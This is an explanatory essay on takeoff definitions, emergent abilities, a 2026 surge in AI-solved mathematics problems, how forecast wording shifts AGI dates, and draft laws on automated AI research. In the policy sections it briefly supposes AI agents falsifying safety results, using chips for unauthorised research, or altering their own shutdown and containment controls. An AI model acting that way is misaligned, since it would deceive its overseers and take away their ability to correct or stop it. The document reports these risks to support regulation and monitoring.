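Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) measures takeoff by what AI can do rather than what it produces. It defines takeoff as the period from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. Fixing the year is sensible because automation would make some tasks much cheaper, and if the weights followed prices, those tasks would count for less just as AI mastered them.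 Davidson expected this period to last about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

| Definition | What it measures | What counts as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Time from human-level AI to superintelligence | Minutes to days |
| Christiano | Whether world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one | A one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it |
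| Davidson | Time from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them | No fixed limit, though three years is quick |

Davidson's interval ends roughly where Bostrom's begins, so a slow takeoff on one definition can be fast on the other. Suppose AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in 2028 and all of them in 2040. Businesses adopt it as it improves, and world output doubles between 2036 and 2040. Then a company uses its new human-level system for AI research and has a superintelligence five days later. This takeoff took 12 years by Davidson's measure and was slow by Christiano's, but Bostrom would call it fast. A finance ministry would have had 12 years to adjust taxes and benefits, while the officials responsible for an emergency shutdown would have had five days. A minister who heard only that experts expected a slow takeoff might prepare for the economic changes but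 not for the emergency.

Newer forecasts replace the single interval with a series of milestones. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* put an AI system vastly better than the best human at AI research in November 2027 and full superintelligence five months later, in April 2028. It estimated that the work between these two milestones would take 95 years without help from AI, with an 80% range from 2.4 years to a million years. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) updated the forecast to expect full automation of coding three to five years later than before. Milestones make it easier to see where two forecasters disagree, but the last milestone is still a system "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks", so all the problems of defining superintelligence remain.

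### Emergent abilities

The best-known dispute about jumps in AI concerns "emergent" abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. On several tests, such as three-digit arithmetic, models scored close to zero or no better than chance until they reached a certain size, above which they did much better. If dangerous abilities appeared in the same way, tests on current models might give no warning that later models would have them.

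Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring could produce the jump. Suppose an answer has ten digits and a model earns a point only if it gets every digit right. If its errors are independent, small improvements on each digit have this effect:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
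| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

As the model's accuracy on single digits rises steadily from 50% to 80%, its test score stays near zero. Beyond 80%, the score rises sharply. Schaeffer and his co-authors found that over 92% of the apparently emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, the jumps largely disappeared.

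This shows that many of the jumps were not sudden changes inside the models, but the jumps still matter. A bank transfer with nine correct digits out of ten goes to the wrong account. A cyberattack that fails at its last step may do little harm, so a gradual improvement in reliability can make a model abruptly more dangerous. Although an all-or-nothing score is often the right way to measure the harm, it is a poor guide to how close a model is to causing it.

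Later work complicated both positions. Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. Performance on some tasks stayed at chance until prediction passed a certain level, even with scoring that gave partial credit, so scoring does not explain every jump. Snell and colleagues (2024) anticipated some jumps by giving small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier. They used the results to predict when it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. Zhao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained small models of each size from different random starting points. On some tasks the runs split into successes and failures, and the share of successes rose gradually with size, so training only one model of each size could have made the improvement look sudden.

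Early warning therefore depends more on whether a finer measurement would have revealed a jump in advance than on whether the jump is "real". For example, an evaluator can record how many steps of an attack a model completes, as well as whether the attack succeeds.

### Mathematics in 2026

The clearest recent candidate for a jump is in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic employee proved with the company's internal models. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

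Whether this is a discontinuity depends on which past rate is used as the trend. From 1992 to 2025 mathematicians resolved fewer than one of these problems a year, and at that rate 32 would have taken more than 34 years. Resolving them in six months is a discontinuity of at least 33 years, which is substantial in AI Impacts' terms. But if the trend is the record pace of four a year, 32 would have taken eight years, and the jump of seven and a half years is too small to qualify.

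Whether there was a discontinuity also depends on how many data points there are. AI Impacts compares each point with the one before it. If each of the 32 solutions is a separate point, each represents only about a year of progress, and none is a discontinuity unless around ten arrived together. After two surprisingly fast results in a row, AI Impacts would usually start a new, steeper trend. On that reading, progress in mathematics accelerated sharply in 2026 but was not discontinuous.

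The count could have risen because AI became much more capable within a few months, because steady improvement crossed a threshold, or because people put far more effort into open problems. Effort certainly increased. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, says a mathematician can now attempt a problem by pasting it into a model, adding a few words of encouragement and waiting an hour or two. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and in October released results on 372 of them. They estimate very roughly that the computing cost $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total was about $1,100 to $11,000 per result.

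Companies do not always report enough to make that calculation. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that finding ten earlier results would cost roughly $2,000 in computing in total. Willison (2026) puts the figure at less than $2,000 per problem, and notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had spent money on and failed to solve.

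Effort alone does not explain the surge well, because a few years ago no amount of it would have worked. djbinder recalls that people then mocked leading models for failing to multiply numbers consistently. If the surge came from brute-force search, a large share of the results should be counterexamples, since a computer can look for those by trying many cases. But only 21% of OpenAI's 372 results were counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Effort probably mattered more for some of the most famous problems. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes equations for 88 hours ran for a combined total of about 100 years.

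A threshold probably explains much of the suddenness, because a proof, like a ten-digit answer, has to be right throughout. For a proof with 100 steps, increasing a system's accuracy on each step from 95% to 99% raises its success rate from under 1% to 37%. Real systems can check and repair their work, so their success rate rises less steeply. A count of full solutions still leaves out partial progress, and about 27% of OpenAI's results settled only special cases.

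The list of problems creates another threshold. Mathematicians remove problems from the list as they solve them, so it contains only those that were too hard for them or that they had not tried hard enough to solve. An AI system could improve steadily from schoolwork to the level of a good professor and still solve almost none of them, then solve many within months once it passed the best mathematicians. In line with this, AI systems matched the world's best school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad in mid-2025 and began solving the famous problems in large numbers about a year later. Epoch AI's index of general capability rose at a steady rate until the summer of 2026, which also suggests a threshold, although the index does not cover unreleased models and its data stop before OpenAI's October release.

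None of this rules out a jump in mathematical ability itself. When OpenAI announced the ten results, thezvi did not know how far Astra had moved beyond its predecessors in mathematics. Researchers could help settle the question by giving successive models from 2025 and 2026 the same problems and computing budget, with credit for partial results. A score far above the trend would indicate a jump in ability, rather than a smooth improvement that produced a sudden rise in the number of results.

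The surge does not depend on djbinder's ranking, but the count has weaknesses as a measure. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) uses AI models to rank problems by importance, and OpenAI's October release alone included proofs for 90 of the 500. The dates when problems were solved are less reliable. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but that mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. A measure of practical benefit would show no jump so far. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of the October results, though he expects some of their ideas to prove useful once people understand them.

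The list will also stop working as a measure if the surge continues. It has 68 problems left, and at the pace of the past six months AI would solve them in about 13 months. The number of new solutions would then fall to zero, no matter how quickly AI was improving.

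## How the wording of a question changes the forecast

If a measure stops working, a researcher can replace it, but two people who have bet on it may never find out who won. "Next summer will be hot" is clear enough for conversation but too vague to score. A forecaster could instead ask whether the thermometer at Heathrow will reach 38°C before 1 September 2027, according to the Met Office. That question has resolution criteria (38°C at a named place), a date and a source, but it also needs a judge to decide the outcome if the thermometer breaks in July. Questions about AI need the same four things, and a small change in the criteria can move a forecast by decades.

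### Every task or every occupation

The best evidence that wording changes forecasts comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In autumn 2023, the researchers surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues, and described almost the same event in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labor" arrives when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply. In both versions, the researchers told respondents to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to estimate when the machines would be feasible, not when they would be adopted.

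Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached a 50% chance by 2047 for the 1,714 people who answered about tasks, and by 2116 for the 774 who answered about occupations.

Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that do every task better than humans should be able to do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first. The gap has appeared in more than one year, first in the 2016 survey, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes.

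| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, because the two sets of questions differed in several ways. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". This could explain the gap if many respondents expected a disaster to set AI back by generations, which seems unlikely. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and name an occupation likely to be among the last. Thinking about particular jobs may have made automating every occupation seem harder.

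Respondents may also have pictured robots when they read "occupation" and only mental work when they read "task". The occupations they named count somewhat against this, because the largest group chose jobs in computing and mathematics, well ahead of healthcare. *The case for AGI by 2030* suggests that respondents were not thinking very carefully, or expected customers to prefer humans in many jobs. The second explanation would mean they ignored an instruction. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change one feature of the questions at a time.

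The format of the answer also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents estimated the probability that a milestone would arrive by certain years, and the other half estimated the years by which it would have certain probabilities of arriving. For machines that beat people at every task, answers in the first format implied a 50% chance within 34 years, while answers in the second implied a 50% chance within 17 years.

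The forecast dates are now outdated. The same researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to solve a famous mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by about 2050, but OpenAI's agents solved one, on the Navier–Stokes equations, less than three years after the survey. The gap between the two questions' dates is still good evidence about the effect of wording, and the 2023 survey appears to be the latest large one to include both. Other surveys use different definitions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), for example, only required machines to outperform the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, so its dates are not comparable with any in the table.

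### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, tries to avoid such ambiguity by defining AGI through specific tests. The easier of its two main questions, posted in January 2020, is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* The harder one omits the word "weakly". Both require a single unified system to pass four tests. "Unified" means, for example, that the system can explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe its progress in a video game.

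| Question | Test | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | The contest stopped running around 2020, and nobody ever won silver |
| Weak | 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun | Specially trained models passed by 2022 |
| Weak | 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages | GPT-4 scored 700 in 2023, when about 600 was enough |
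| Weak | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Specialised programs finished the rooms years ago, with far more practice |
| Full | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | No accepted demonstration |
| Full | Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions | No accepted demonstration |
| Full | 90% on average, and 75% in every subject, on a large set of exam questions | Leading models passed the average in 2024 |
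| Full | 90% at the first attempt on a set of interview-level programming problems | Developers have mostly moved on to harder tests |

Some of these tests became poor measures even before AI passed them. The designers of the Winograd schemas wanted questions that a system could not answer from statistical patterns in text. According to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, statistical methods did far better than expected, so a high score did not show understanding. In 2024 Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology exam questions they checked, so a system that gave only correct answers might fail to reach 75% in that subject.

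The Turing test caused the most trouble. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the hardest of the four weak tests because it is the only one in which judges try to expose the machine. After the contest ended, Metaculus's administrators had to decide what would have won it. They concluded that the judges must be reasonably well informed, partly because judges in old contests had asked chatbots Winograd questions. A looser reading would have been satisfied in 2025, when Jones and Bergen found that people in five-minute text chats picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

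Both questions are still open. In October 2025, forecasters expected weak AGI in October 2027 and full AGI in June 2033. In the second half of 2026, the Metaculus forecasts were September 2027 for weak AGI and November 2030 for full AGI. By mid-November, the full AGI estimate in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* had moved to April 2030. The weak AGI forecast hardly changed in a year of very rapid progress. One possible reason is that the remaining obstacle is partly practical, because a company gains little from organising a Loebner-style contest or making its best model play a game from 1984.

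Forecasters on a third Metaculus question put superintelligence 28 months after weak AGI. Adding that to the September 2027 estimate for weak AGI gives January 2030, ten months before the date Metaculus then showed for full AGI. The sum is rough, because different groups answered the questions and medians can't simply be added. But superintelligence could come first in the forecasts if some forecasters expect a machine to outthink humanity before anyone gives it the model-car test that the full AGI question requires.

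Forecasts can also differ when the wording is the same. *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, copies the criteria of the full question but has shown an expected date in 2036. Few people traded on it, and an expected date is an average, so a few very late guesses can make it later.

### Milestones for panels and scenario writers

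The newest large panel uses a definition based on jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from AI experts and people with a strong forecasting record, collected in April and May 2026. Respondents had to imagine a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system could cost at most five times as much to run as human labour.

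The median expert gave an 80% chance that such a system would exist before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Without that condition, the chance reaches 50% around 2057, because 50% is 62.5% of 80%, which falls between the experts' median of 2050 and their 75% date of 2065. In a footnote, the institute also paraphrases the milestone as beating "the top human performance" on most non-physical work. That is a higher bar than the 90th percentile, so the 2050 forecast does not apply to it.

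The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, defines most of its milestones by whom AI could replace. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets out the main ones:

- An Automated Coder can replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher makes all of the company's human researchers obsolete.
- A Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
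- Artificial Superintelligence is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The last definition includes a margin, which most definitions of superintelligence omit, but it does not specify the scale for measuring it. If the median professional scores 100 and the best human 150, superintelligence starts at 250 when the gap between them is measured in points and at about 338 when it is measured as a ratio.

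Until August 2026, the group also had not made clear whether its forecast dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Their supplementary material implied that the dates did, while some of the forecasters assumed the opposite. All their dates now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

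### Forecasts of the explosion itself

Few forecasters have given a date or probability for an intelligence explosion, and those few have used the term for different events. Grace and colleagues presented an argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could cause "technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude ..." in "less than 5 years". They asked how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct", and the median answer was "about even chance". No event could settle that question, because it concerns the quality of an argument.

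Grace and colleagues also asked about a dramatic increase in the global rate of technological progress. The median researcher gave it a 20% chance of happening within two years after machines outperform humans at every task, and an 80% chance within 30 years. Someone could therefore cite the same survey to show that researchers consider an intelligence explosion unlikely, as likely as not, or very likely.

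In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published a forecast under the headline "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) actually predict, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They describe this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

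In the group's 2025 model, the intelligence explosion is the stage that begins once AI has fully automated AI research. Some of the model's simulations then reach superintelligence within months, but in others the explosion stalls until the company gets more computing power. The headline could therefore come true as the group uses the term, even if progress never became fast enough to meet Chan and colleagues' definition, which requires years of advances in months.

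Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, so he disagrees with the AI Futures Project about the date itself. He also counts such a system as a form of superintelligence, while the group reserves that word for a later milestone. He lists six things that "timeline" might mean, from the arrival of a particular capability to the death of everyone on Earth.

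### Questions that resolve and questions that matter

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also forecast the time horizon AI would reach by the end of 2026, meaning how long a task it would complete with 80% success on METR's test. The median answers from the experts, the skilled forecasters and the public were all between three and four hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported three hours and six minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Anyone can check the forecasts against an excellent source with almost no judgment, but it is hard to know what the answer means for anything else. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had used time horizons to predict the Automated Coder, but came to doubt whether any finite time horizon corresponds to it.

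Their own milestones, by contrast, are hard to judge. It matters a great deal whether a company could do without its researchers, but no company has to make that choice, so a judge would have to guess what the company would prefer. The company might also have commercial or legal reasons to misstate its preference.

A question with strict criteria can resolve later or earlier than the event people care about. The Metaculus question on full AGI could stay open after AI had transformed the economy, because no single system had assembled the car that the question requires. It could also resolve too early. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a bet on whether the system that resolves the question will fall short of what the bet's creator would call AGI. The probability that it will fall short stood at 76%, though only a handful of people had traded.

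Forecasters can interpret even a carefully worded question differently. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, defined a "3X acceleration" of progress through growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency. Some participants still seem to have read the term differently.

**Bundling** several indicators makes a question less dependent on any one test. Metaculus requires all four, so the last one to be met sets the date. Averaging the indicators avoids this, but the result depends on the method of averaging. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared many measures with their AI 2027 scenario and concluded that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They averaged over categories of prediction. The median over individual predictions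 was 84%, which they consider a worse indicator. Counted from the scenario's publication in April 2025, a pace of 65% moves its takeoff from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. A pace of 84% would move it to between May 2027 and mid-2028.

**Conditional questions** separate a forecast about technology from a forecast about politics. Fifteen Metaculus users estimated that AGI would arrive in May 2030 if three AI labs constrained their systems' capabilities before 2026, and in April 2028 if they did not. The labs did not, so Metaculus annulled the first forecast, and the predicted two-year delay can never be checked. The AI Futures Project's forecasts have the same weakness. If governments slow AI down and no Superhuman AI Researcher appears in 2027, the prediction will be neither right nor wrong, and people will argue about whether the slowdown was "substantial".

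Expert juries can recognise AGI in a form that the question's author did not foresee. The Forecasting Research Institute counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of its panellists agree that a system meets the definition. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* depended on agreement among unnamed "industry experts", and one trader refused to bet on those terms because they considered such experts biased. A named panel with a voting rule is better because it at least establishes who decides and how. But a forecaster must then predict the panel's opinion as well as the technology, and most of the people who will vote on a question that runs to 2100 have not yet joined the panel.

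## Automated AI research as a substitute for the explosion

A government that wants to prevent an intelligence explosion has to act before one happens, so it can't wait, as a forecaster can, for a panel to decide whether one has occurred. Many policy writers therefore leave the explosion undefined and propose rules for its presumed cause, AI systems that do AI research. Chan and colleagues, for example, find the onset of an explosion hard to determine precisely, but still suggest that governments prepare to pause particular AI research workloads in data centres and consider making companies meet safety conditions before they scale up automated research.

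The argument is that AI cannot accelerate its own progress without doing a large part of the research. Company records can show AI's share of that research before progress becomes unusually fast. A rule that takes effect at a set level of automation should therefore apply in time, without anyone having to decide what counts as an explosion.

The assumption that automating AI research will accelerate progress is weak. A company could automate nearly all its research and still progress at an ordinary pace. Besides diminishing returns and scarce computing power, Chan and colleagues point to limited data, tasks that AI cannot do, and processes that are slow whoever runs them. New internet text, for example, will probably appear too slowly after 2028 to sustain even today's pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, AI can generate its own practice problems and check the answers, but in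 biology it may have to wait for laboratory results.

Supporters of regulating automation have a second argument, which does not depend on acceleration. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, separate the dangers of automated research from the dangers of rapid progress. AI agents might falsify the results of a safety experiment or use the company's chips for unauthorised research, and either would be dangerous however fast AI progresses. These dangers are a good reason for monitoring and security rules but a weaker reason for a ban, because a company that reliably caught such behaviour would have dealt with the danger.

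### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Legislators usually speak of "self-improving AI" or "recursive self-improvement", but people who use these phrases disagree about how much of the work AI must do. Ord sets no minimum, and his definition covers both an AI system that edits its own files and one that builds an entirely new system. By this definition, recursive self-improvement is at least ten years old, since one of Ord's examples is a 2016 project that used AI to find better ways to train neural networks.

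Two definitions of recursive self-improvement from Anthropic lead to opposite conclusions about whether it is already happening. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2026 that it "is starting to happen across the industry" (quoted in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). His colleagues Favaro and Clark use a stricter definition that requires full automation, which no AI company has achieved.

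Ord's definition suits his purpose, which is to compare feedback loops that explode with ones that fizzle out. It would be too broad for a ban, since it covers an engineer who asks a chatbot to fix one line of training code. A ban that applied only to full automation would be easy to avoid, because a company could keep one person involved. It might also take effect too late if progress accelerated while people were still doing the last few tasks.

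### Drawing the line at human approval

Another approach is to ask whether a person approved the improvement. In 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, including Turing Award winners, proposed a red line under which no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human ...". Clymer and colleagues extend the red line to improving other AI systems, which matters because companies mostly use a model to help build a separate successor.

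An inspector could apply this line without measuring intelligence or the speed of progress, but it is hard to decide what counts as approval. Clymer and colleagues say that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. Someone who barely looks at the code can still click "approve" on every change, and Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving work one does not understand is meaningless. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

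The rest of the wording is stricter than it first appears. The red line requires human assistance as well as approval, so an AI system that improved itself without human help would cross it even with permission. The red line also covers what a system is able to do, so a company would have to show that its controls could stop a system that tried to improve itself. This is much harder than showing that no system has tried.

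### Two thresholds from a workshop

Clymer and colleagues brought 20 experts together for two days to make the red line more concrete. The group agreed on two thresholds. The first is reached when AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering". A company meets this threshold when giving up AI agents in its software research would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers.

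If AI doubles a company's output, giving it up would halve that output. Laying off half the staff would reduce output by somewhat less than half, because the remaining people would duplicate less of each other's work. With the earlier allowance for duplication (a λ of 0.75), the layoffs would reduce output by about 41%, so the company reaches the threshold when AI makes its staff about 1.7 times as productive. Anthropic's engineers estimate that AI makes them about four times as productive, and even half of that would be enough.

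The threshold measures how much a company depends on AI, not how fast the company is progressing. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers learning a new programming library. Those who used AI became worse at understanding, reading and debugging code, and on average were not significantly faster. If the same happened to a company's researchers, giving up AI would set the company back more every year, even though AI had never sped up their work.

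The second threshold is much closer to an intelligence explosion. A developer crosses it if AI agents can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities "with little compute and little human assistance". The workshop group defined each part:

- "Rapidly" means, for example, within a year.
- "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.
- "Little compute" means less than 100 times what leading developers use for training at the time.
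- "Little human assistance" means no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give.

These definitions are unusually specific, but the one for compute sets a high limit. If the leading training runs cost $1 billion, an improvement that needed $99 billion of computing would still count as cheap. No one could observe AI crossing the threshold, because that depends on what the agents would achieve over the following year. Clymer and colleagues think AI may never reach this threshold, and they call both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action".

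The first threshold can therefore be estimated but is only loosely connected to an explosion, while the second is closely connected but almost impossible to test. One of 25 AI researchers whom Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed in 2026 considered this a general problem, saying that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an explosion (quoted by Bodkin and colleagues). Fourteen of the 25 nevertheless ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk.

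### The British offence

ControlAI's May draft of the British bill would make it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to intentionally engage in "automated AI research and development". The draft defines this as the objective of enabling AI systems "acting with material autonomy" to carry out AI research "to a substantial extent". Its examples include choosing hypotheses, training and testing AI systems, generating training data, and designing or manufacturing AI hardware.

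The draft defines the offence by an objective, so a company's stated ambitions would be evidence against the company. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. If OpenAI pursued that goal in Britain, a prosecutor would have little trouble proving intent.

"Substantial extent" would be harder to prove, because the draft does not define it. A court could count lines of code, hours of work, computing power or important decisions, and might reach a different answer with each. It is also unclear whether AI must do a substantial part of all the company's research or only of one activity on the list. Every leading AI company would already qualify if "substantial" meant "more than minor or trivial", as the Equality Act 2010 defines it, but a court that took the word to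 mean "most" might acquit all of them.

The draft is more precise about "material autonomy", which has two parts:

1. The AI system determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research.
2. No person has specified or approved these "in advance of each material stage" of its direction or design.

Approval therefore has to come before the work. This is stricter than the red line, which leaves the timing of approval open. But a manager could still approve a hundred research plans each morning without reading them.

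The test could also miss one possible route to an explosion. Clymer and colleagues describe "recursive learning", in which an AI system improves through a fixed procedure. It generates training data, trains on it, and so gets better at generating more. If a person approved that procedure at the start, the system would arguably have no material autonomy, however quickly it improved.

The draft also still relies partly on the concept it was meant to replace. It classes automated research as an "ASI (artificial superintelligence) precursor accelerant", which it defines as an objective that, if achieved, would be reasonably expected to make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible. The minister must put automated research on the list of accelerants. A court might treat that listing as conclusive, but a defendant could argue that a particular project had no bearing on superintelligence,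 and the jury would then need to know what superintelligence is.

### Khanna's bill

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, plans a bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, that would ban self-improving AI until safeguards exist. *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) described the bill on 29 September 2026, based on a summary that Khanna had given to CNBC. Khanna had not yet introduced the bill, and Stan had not seen its text, so any definitions in it may settle questions that the summary leaves open.

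According to the summary, the ban would cover models that "recursively self-improve", or that "on their own" alter their "core objectives", containment or shutdown controls. It would end for each activity once federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity. The agency would license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors inside each leading company would report to it.

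The part about containment and shutdown controls is the clearest, because a log can record whether a model altered the program that switches it off. "Core objectives" are harder to check, because developers cannot simply read a trained model's goals from a file. "Recursively self-improve" is the vaguest term, and the summary doesn't make clear whether "on their own" applies to it. If it does, research that a person supervises may be legal; otherwise, the ban could be nearly as broad as Ord's definition.

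The criminal penalties depend less on that phrase than the ban does. They would apply to employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, and to people who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. A prosecutor could win a conviction for disabling a kill switch without proving that any model had improved itself. The British draft, by contrast, makes the vague term an element of the crime.

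### Three hard cases

Suppose first that AI writes code for the next model and an engineer approves it. If the engineer chooses the method and the AI only writes the program, the AI has no material autonomy under the British draft. If the AI receives a broad request, chooses the method itself and presents finished code, the engineer's approval probably comes too late. This second way of working is spreading. Bodkin and colleagues report that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, placed Anthropic one step below a coming stage at which Claude starts most of the agents itself and people "monitor by exception".

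A customer-service agent might rewrite its own instructions after a complaint and write small programs to help with refunds, improving itself repeatedly without anyone approving each change. The British draft, read literally, may cover this agent because its list includes modifying "self-correction mechanisms for AI systems". The developer's best defence would be that handling refunds better does not bring superintelligence closer. Khanna's bill might also cover the agent, and if the agent's instructions counted as "core objectives", changing them would be a separate ground for the ban. Covering the agent makes little sense under either text, because the underlying model stays the same and the gains probably stop after a few rounds.

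The last case is AI that designs the chips AI runs on. The British draft expressly includes this if the AI system influences the design and no person approves it at each stage. Khanna's summary probably does not, because a model that designs a chip has not changed itself, although the new agency would regulate the advanced chips that AI companies use. Better chips take longer than better software to speed up AI progress, so a government might reasonably leave chip design out of an emergency measure and include it in a permanent law.

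| Case | 2024 red line | British draft | Khanna's bill, as summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes code for the next model and a person approves it | Not crossed, if the approval is meaningful and the person also helps | Depends on whether the person approved the method beforehand | Unclear |
| An agent tunes its own prompts and tools | Crossed, unless approving the feature in general is enough | Possibly an offence | Possibly banned |
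| AI designs AI chips | Not crossed, unless better chips count as improving AI systems | An offence if nobody approves each stage in advance | Probably not banned |

This kind of vagueness does less harm in a law that only requires monitoring. According to the office of Rep. Whitesides, the proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would help the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, track AI's ability to improve itself. If the agency mistakenly counted the customer-service agent, no one would go to prison, but its statistics would be slightly misleading.

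California may soon face the harder version of the problem. KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that a state senator introduced a package on 7 December that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* reports that the package would also limit the computing resources organisations can use. Officials can measure computing resources more easily than self-improvement.

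### Measuring automation

A regulator who wanted a number instead of a verbal test could start with the 14 metrics that Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. The metrics cover the extent of automation, the pace of AI progress, and the "oversight gap" between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets. Measuring the first two separately lets an observer test whether automation is speeding up progress.

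Researchers compare teams by giving the same AI research tasks to people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. If AI alone does as well as the mixed team, the people add nothing that the test can detect. The comparison is costly because skilled participants are expensive to hire, and it is hard to repeat fairly a year later with different people. The tasks are also tidier than real research, where the goal is often unclear.

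Software on researchers' computers could record how long they spend writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI's work. A shift from writing to reviewing would be strong evidence of automation, and better than a test score because it comes from actual work. But the software would miss time researchers spend thinking away from their computers, and employees may object to it.

To track defects, the company takes a random sample of AI-generated analyses and code, then records who checked each item and any defects found later. If defects become more common, checking is probably not keeping up with the AI's output. Companies may define defects differently, and the count excludes undiscovered ones.

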